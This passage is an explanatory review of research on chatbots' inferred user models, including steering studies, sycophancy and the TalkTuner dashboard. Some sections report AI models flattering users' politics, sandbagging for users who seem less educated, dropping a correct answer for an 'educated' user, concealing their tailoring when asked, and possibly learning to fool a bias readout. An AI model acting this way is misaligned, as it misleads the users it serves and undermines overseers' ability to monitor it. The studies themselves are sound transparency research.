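A more basic objection to steering is that the student supplied the low status in this example, and nobody had written anything that suggested poverty. To conclude that a poor person would get the same answer, researchers would have to show that ordinary clues change the user model in a similar way, and that the answer changes as a result.

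Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap in 2025 with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They measured how traits in the input changed the user model, then how editing the user model changed the answers to 120 requests. In all the open models they tested, editing the user model had the same effect as telling the chatbot about the user. As the researchers raised the chatbot's estimate of the user's wealth, the prices of the items it suggested gradually rose. Their probes, trained on artificial conversations, predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, although Garg's question about the floor applies here too. Chen and colleagues call the analysis "delicate" because the clues about a user are subtle and mixed with other variables.

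Removing a naturally occurring signal comes closer to what critics of steering should want. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their identity, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They used 50 pairs for each of nine groups and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The recommendations shifted significantly for seven of the nine groups in three models, six in another and four in the last. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the films in every model, while hints that the user was white changed them in none, perhaps because the default list already matched what the models associate with white viewers.

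The more a model's internal representations differed between the hinted and neutral conversations, the more the films generally changed, with a correlation as high as 0.87. In the three smaller models, Yan and colleagues then removed the direction linked to a hint while the model was answering. This could suppress the shift, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping. Its success varied, and whether it could remove one trait's influence without disturbing another's depended heavily on the model and the trait. Because the hints came from the conversation and not from the researchers' steering, Viégas's claim that hidden representations affect ordinary answers now has better support than it did in 2023.

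### Sycophancy

Viégas also used an example in which researchers introduced themselves to a chatbot and then asked whether it would rather have a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. The chatbot chose the smaller government when they said they were a 68-year-old conservative man from Texas, and the bigger one when they said they were a 45-year-old liberal woman from San Francisco. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give answers that match what it takes to be the user's views.

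Harvard Magazine credits the study to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The 2024 slides cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022) and attribute the example to a model made by Anthropic. The slides are right, because Anthropic led the work. One of the many authors was at MIRI at the time, which may explain the mix-up. The study tested sycophancy across a large set of generated biographies, so the Texan and the Californian illustrate a measured tendency. The same line of research reported "sandbagging", in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem less educated.

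Viégas's own example from ChatGPT is weaker. In the Coconote transcript, a user who claims to be a Harvard business student who believes in free markets asks whether the United States should regulate AI, and gets a balanced analysis. A user who claims to work for a nonprofit that wants to curb corporate power is told that experts broadly agree on the need for some regulation. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so her team would have had to ask each version many times, not once, to show that the persona made the difference. Both users had also stated their politics, as had the Texan and the Californian, so the chatbot did not need to infer anything. These examples support the claim that a user's identity can change an answer, but not that the chatbot builds a hidden profile.

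*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, a newer paper, tested 26 commercial and 26 open models for a tendency to favor the user's side of a conversation over the chatbot's own. Among the open models, the bias was clear in those trained to follow instructions but weak in those trained to reason step by step. Further training on human preferences increased the bias, while training on written-out reasoning reduced it. These results fit the concern about training on people's preferred answers, since people may prefer to hear that they are right. But siding with the user in a disagreement is not quite the same as guessing their politics and agreeing in advance.

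*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* connects sycophancy directly to the user model. In the experiment, Llama 2 gave the correct answer, 18, to an arithmetic problem about selling duck eggs, and the user insisted that the answer was 22. When the experimenter steered the user model toward "educated", Llama 2 almost always changed its answer to 22. It usually kept its original answer when the user model was steered toward "uneducated". The supposedly educated user got the worse result, so a higher status in the user model does not always bring better treatment.

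### How unequal current answers are

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separate what users say about themselves from what a chatbot infers. They point out that the lab's artificial conversations mixed the two, because the language model that wrote them had filled them with its own stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, controlling whether users stated their age, gender, race or class and whether they mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a stereotype. They examined three open models, from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI.

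When users stated nothing about themselves, all three models inferred traits, particularly gender and race, from the stereotyped topics. All three also sometimes got a user's gender wrong after the user had stated it. In one example, a man introduces himself as a man and talks about designing clothes, and Google's Gemma 2 then treats him as a woman. Steering the user model back toward the stated identity largely corrected these mistakes, so the user model is a possible way to correct bias as well as a source of it.

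A chatbot's wrong guess about a hobbyist may do little harm, but the same kind of guess could affect medical or legal advice. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two larger open models, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It placed the same yes-or-no question after conversations with different users and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The models' answers varied with the user's apparent identity.

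The size and even the direction of such effects can depend on how the chatbot learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) signaled the same traits through direct statements, names and past conversations. Most differences between age groups were not statistically significant, but in one set of questions, the gap between users aged 35 to 54 and those over 55 was +0.009 when users stated their age and −0.019 when the model had to infer it from a chat history written by people. Both gaps were significant, so a researcher who used only one method could report a bias in either direction.

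Chatbots do not use every clue they receive. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that listen to speech, where a voice can give away age and gender. The models' choices mostly resembled those that the underlying text models made without any demographic information. Across these studies, chatbots treat people differently according to who they seem to be more for some traits, clues and requests than for others, so a general claim that they do this is hard to defend. Most of this evidence comes from open models, not from the most widely used chatbots.

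### When it helps to know the user

Some of this tailoring is welcome. A ten-year-old who asks how vaccines work needs a different explanation than a nurse does, and Viégas would presumably like a chatbot to use adjectives that match her gender. At Radcliffe, she left open whether it should matter who the user is. Wattenberg described the user model to Weaver as "an effective way of tailoring answers, but also a problematic way".

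The flight example illustrates a possible limit on tailoring answers to users. A chatbot that mentioned cheaper connecting flights first would help a poorer traveler, but telling them that direct flights do not exist helps nobody. The question about the size of government, by contrast, has no correct answer. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives each user the impression that an independent adviser shares their opinion. Film recommendations are harder to judge because some people would like films chosen for someone like them, while others would resent being typecast. Users can object only if they know it is happening.

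Asking a chatbot what it assumes about a user does not reliably reveal those assumptions. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots did not disclose that they tailored their answers, even when users asked. In their own tests, some models avoided stating a user's traits even though probes could read those traits from the models' internal numbers. These findings make the invisibility of such assumptions to users one of the better-supported parts of Viégas's argument. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of the guesses that language models make about users from their questions alone, adds that other software could store such guesses as profiles that users cannot inspect or correct.

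Much less is known about how these hidden guesses affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalized chatbots affect their users over the longer term, but it told the chatbots not to speculate about users beyond the information they had received. It therefore could not measure the effect of inferred traits, and it calls this an important gap.

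## The proposal to give chatbots a dashboard

Viégas wants companies to show people these hidden guesses on a dashboard, a display beside the chat. She explains the idea with steam locomotives. In 2023 she visited the National Railway Museum in York and noticed that the earliest engines had controls for moving and stopping, but nothing to measure their water use. As Harvard Magazine reports, she told the Radcliffe audience that locomotives exploded and people died, while builders kept making more powerful ones because they were useful. Gauges came later, as did the dynamometer car, a laboratory on rails that recorded a locomotive's speed and its coal and water use. Safety improved, she said, and that gave her "a lot of hope".

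The comparison supports the modest claim that measuring the right quantities can make a machine safer, even if most of its users could not explain how it works. It is less useful for deciding what to measure. Because pressure has an agreed unit, an engineer can check one gauge against another and mark the point at which a boiler becomes dangerous. Truthfulness has no such unit, and there is no agreed limit on how strongly a chatbot may assume that someone is poor. Stronger construction and regular inspections also helped make boilers safer, along with gauges.

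The dynamometer car is an odd model for a display meant for lay users, because engineers read its instruments and passengers never saw them. Household appliances are a closer match. In *From Victorian Trains to Chatbots* (2024), Harvard's announcement of a joint talk, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that if toasters and coffeemakers display their internal state, people should expect the same of AI.

### A user model and a system model

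In their 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a display that would run alongside the conversation and draw on two of the network's internal models, the user model and the system model. The system model is the chatbot's representation of itself and its current mode, such as stating facts or telling fiction.

In their 2025 article, *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a widely reported exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user "You have not been a good user" and added "I have been a good Bing". They take this as a hint that the network represented the user as bad and itself as good. The exchange alone cannot establish that, because the network could have been imitating how quarrels usually go in its training text.

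Their closest working example is the screen in a Tesla, which shows drivers the road as the car's software represents it. Tesla's engineers designed that representation, whereas researchers have to find the one inside a chatbot and then work out what it means.

Choosing what to display may be even harder. A programming assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, but some developers would find the estimate reassuring and others insulting. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest borrowing the old test for speech, whether something is true, necessary and kind. They would highlight, as a low-fuel light does, any sign that the system is judging the user negatively, and perhaps any sudden changes. They expect that only long experience with real users will show which features are useful.

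The lab thinks the readings can be useful without being precise. In its paper on TalkTuner, it notes that the fuel gauges in early cars swung wildly as the car moved but still showed drivers whether there was any fuel left. This defense works better for the user model than for the system model. People know their own age and gender, so they can tell when the display is wrong about them. They can't check a reading about the chatbot itself in this way, so someone else must validate it before they can rely on it.

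### The fact-to-fiction warning

At Radcliffe, Viégas said she wanted a warning light for the moment when a chatbot has "just flipped from fact to fiction". Someone writing a story about a historical figure might stop to ask when that person really died, and the light would warn them if the chatbot was still in storytelling mode.

The proposed indicator light would detect the kind of text the chatbot is producing, not whether a statement is correct. If someone asks what year two countries signed a treaty and the chatbot gives the wrong year in the tone of an encyclopedia, the light would stay off because the chatbot is still in its factual mode. The user may take that as a sign that the date is right.

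Other gauges could catch some of these errors. Viégas and Wattenberg cite research suggesting that language models can sometimes represent whether they know an answer, and they hope to find features related to deception. A confidence gauge might show that the network was guessing, and a deception gauge might show that it had represented the right year but given another. Neither would catch a mistake that the network had learned from its training text and repeated with no internal sign of doubt. A fiction light could still be worth having if its label makes clear how little it covers.

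### TalkTuner

The lab has built the user-model half of the proposal. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel on the left showing the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner runs on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

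To train probes, the lab needed conversations labeled with facts about the user. It found no suitable collection, so it had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, 1,000 to 1,500 for each category, such as "older adult" or "upper class". GPT-4 read the conversations and guessed the users' attributes. Its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably judge education. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

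For each conversation, the team added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another trait, and recorded the 5,120 internal numbers at the sentence's last word. They trained a probe for each category to distinguish that category from the others. These reading probes performed very well on conversations held back from training.

The team trained a second set of probes, the control probes, to steer the answers, using the network's internal numbers at the end of the user's message. They pushed those numbers along the probes' directions in ten consecutive layers, or stages of processing, and repeated the push until the answer was complete. They tested this with 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Llama 2 answered each question twice, steered toward opposite identities,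 and the team asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the identities.

| Trait | Reading accuracy | Steering success with reading probes | Steering success with control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The reading scores come from artificial users, so the team also tried the gender probes on comments by 3,044 real Reddit users. The reading probe scored 85% and the control probe 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The steering scores show that the controls changed the answers in ways GPT-4 associates with each group. But the direction that works best for reading a trait differs from the one that works best for changing it, so what a dashboard displays is not exactly what its controls change.

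All four traits begin as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most likely category for each, with a confidence percentage. The controls are closer to switches, though Weaver describes them as sliders. An arrow sets a category to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

### What nineteen people made of it

The lab asked 19 people to plan a trip, an exercise routine and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with its controls for the third. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had at least a college degree.

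After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Weaver writes that the bot became more accurate as it "engaged with more users", but the paper reports improvement over the turns of a conversation. The difference matters because Weaver then links the improvement to the commercial value of such profiles. A system that learned from each new user would accumulate knowledge about the public, but TalkTuner only had more clues about its current user as the conversation went on.

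The 78% is also less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants were adults with a degree, and 11 were women. A panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, even if the two participants over 35 were both older than 64. The study did not collect data on socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of that reading is unknown. Averaged over all turns, the display was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

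The dashboard can be wrong about a user and still accurately show how the chatbot has classified them. One man who was getting dress suggestions from the chatbot found that the dashboard listed him as a woman. This served Viégas's purpose, because the display showed him why the answer was bad and gave him a way to correct it. He would have been happy with a stereotypical answer based on his real gender, so he would not have wanted all stereotyping removed.

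Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. When one changed his socioeconomic status to "low", a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days, a kind of bias the team had not anticipated. Three people got fuller answers with their gender set to male than to female. Another participant got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that those settings did not match her own profile.

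Participants rated their wish to see the user model at an average of 6.1 out of 7. But five found the inferences uncomfortable, one because "AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen", and seven worried about privacy. Another participant said a poor person might dislike having to set the status to "low" by hand. Some of the discomfort may be appropriate, since the guesses existed before the panel revealed them. One participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

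Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct. Correct guesses are a poor reason to trust it, because a chatbot can estimate someone's age perfectly and still give them bad medical advice. In the abstract for their March 2025 Berkman Klein Center talk, *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?*, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that this kind of transparency can help people work with AI "more effectively, safely, and enjoyably". The study has good evidence for enjoyment but did not measure effectiveness or safety.

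### The MIT neural transparency studies

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tested a related display on more people. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the instructions that set its personality before any conversation. Their interface shows the chatbot's likely traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, as wedges of different lengths around a circle. It therefore displays the system model rather than the user model that TalkTuner displays.

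All the participants predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait, and half then saw the display. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyze, expecting more empathy and honesty and less sycophancy than the readings showed. The display did not lead people to revise their instructions more often, produce different chatbots or feel more able to predict unintended behavior. Those who saw it rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and ended with more trust in their chatbot than those who did not (5.60 against 5.13). However, the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the display may not have caused the gap. Pataranutaporn concluded in an interview for MIT's *3 Questions* (2026) that "transparency alone is not enough".

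The study also casts doubt on a truth gauge. The team compared the readings with the level of each trait that a prompt was supposed to produce. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to make things up. Hallucination is the trait that matters most for Viégas's fact-to-fiction light, though the study used a small model and tested general tendencies rather than particular false statements.

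The follow-up dropped hallucination and tracked six other traits through a live conversation. To find the direction v for a trait, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, took the average internal numbers when Llama 3.1 expressed the trait and subtracted the average when it expressed the opposite. If h is the vector at the end of the user's latest message, the score is

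s = (h · v) / ‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The team then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits. Because h is available before the chatbot starts to reply, the display can change before the answer appears.

The 246 participants each chatted for ten minutes in two sessions. Nobody had a display in the first. In the second, one group had none, one had a fixed picture based on the system prompt, and one had a picture that changed with every message, along with a chart of past readings. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. The researchers measured how far each rating r was from the average score s for the conversation:

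error = √[(1/6) Σ (r − s)²].

People with either display made smaller errors than those without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. Errors were smaller with the changing display than with the fixed one, by a similar margin. Only the group without a display became more confident in its ability to predict the chatbot.

These results show that people who could see the gauge gave ratings closer to its readings. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy a number because they had to combine readings from the whole conversation, but that does not make the readings correct. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible score for empathy, but the gauge had averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, although the chatbot's replies did read as supportive. Another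 participant, who saw a fixed picture showing mild empathy, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live readings, which this participant could not see, had also turned negative, which is evidence that the gauge was accurate.

Three human validators checked part of the method by rating a sample of system prompts, and their ratings were usually within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. They did not rate any conversations. Asking people who had never seen the gauge to rate the transcripts would be a better test of whether the display helps users judge how a chatbot behaves.

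### Stereotypes, hidden biases and misuse

Some participants at the 2025 Berkman Klein workshop that Weaver describes worried about stereotyped probes. These are a particular problem for a dashboard, which should reveal the chatbot's stereotypes without adding any from the conversations used to train the probes. Using real conversations, as the workshop proposed, would help to separate the chatbot's stereotypes from those in the training conversations.

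Others thought that such displays simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them. Viégas and Wattenberg argue in their article that showing a few important dimensions can be useful without a full account of the network, and the Google Flights case suggests that more numbers would not help lay users. But people may assume that a short list is complete. TalkTuner has no reading for a user's political views, although Viégas's main example of sycophancy is about politics. Someone could correct all four traits it shows and still get an answer tailored to their party.

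The workshop also discussed whether models might learn to hide their biases. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a system might fool the readout, or trick a user into describing it. They think the readout would still help because it would give people information that the system could not easily use, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its emotions. That norm would not prevent a more likely problem, in which a company trains its chatbot until the dashboard looks acceptable. The training could alter the numbers that the probe reads and leave the biased answers in place. Developers would need to keep some probes out of training and compare the readings with what the chatbot does.

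Someone trying to make a chatbot say something harmful could watch the gauges to see which messages were working. Viégas and Wattenberg compare this to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast they can go but makes driving safer overall. They offer no evidence on how large the risk would be. Attackers can already train probes on open models, so a public dashboard would mainly help people attacking closed ones.

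### Why companies might not show it

Harvard Magazine's report of the Radcliffe talk cites political incentives as an obstacle, and Viégas placed her hope in further research and regulation. Companies have their own reasons to build the instruments, because their engineers need to find faults, as railway engineers did. But companies have less reason to show the instruments to customers, since a panel showing "female" beside a shorter answer would be evidence of discrimination.

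Regulation may be slow to solve this. In their article, Viégas and Wattenberg pair speedometers with speed limits and say it is hard to agree on limits for AI until people can see its internal processes. If companies wait for lawmakers before building dashboards, they would delay the regulation itself. One of the workshop's proposals, to give users access to the traits a system infers about them, could come first because nobody has to decide what a safe reading is.

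Companies could also profit from keeping the dashboard's readings to themselves. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who directs the Berkman Klein Center, tried the dashboard for a 2025 article in The Atlantic. Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* quotes his example of asking what to bring to a baby shower. The system classified him as a young, middle-class woman and suggested diapers. When he said the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, it raised its estimate of his class and suggested Gucci Baby. When he added that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from a factory in Queens, it classified him as a working-class man and suggested a practical blanket.

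Zittrain imagined a car dealer's chatbot that learns from friendly conversation how much a buyer will spend. He noted that such information comes from "unguarded conversations rather than mere search queries". Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) adds that a chatbot can respond to a person's concerns, which gives it more influence than a fixed advertisement. Several TalkTuner participants had feared targeted advertising, and Viégas asked Weaver what happens to privacy if a chatbot uses its guesses about people.

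Zittrain proposes asking or requiring companies to tell users what their models assume about them and to let users correct it. Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) also quotes his suggestion that if people can measure a model's stereotypes accurately, they can try to insist that it "believe" something different. A buyer who could see the dealer's estimate would at least know to be careful. But a probe also turns numbers that only specialists could interpret into a label such as "upper class", which a company can store and sell. A dashboard would therefore need a rule that keeps the readings on the user's screen and bars the company from storing them or using them for sales.

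No major chatbot appears to offer such a display. In their May 2026 paper, Karny and colleagues say that current chat interfaces show only the model's output. Viégas and Wattenberg mention work on controls for a chatbot's internal features at the start-up Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, but say that these do not explicitly address the user model. Some chatbots let people view and delete a list of saved memories, but the list does not show what the network infers while it writes an answer. Even after someone deletes every memory, mentioning a dress can still lead the network to guess their gender. Only the company that runs a closed chatbot could add such a display.
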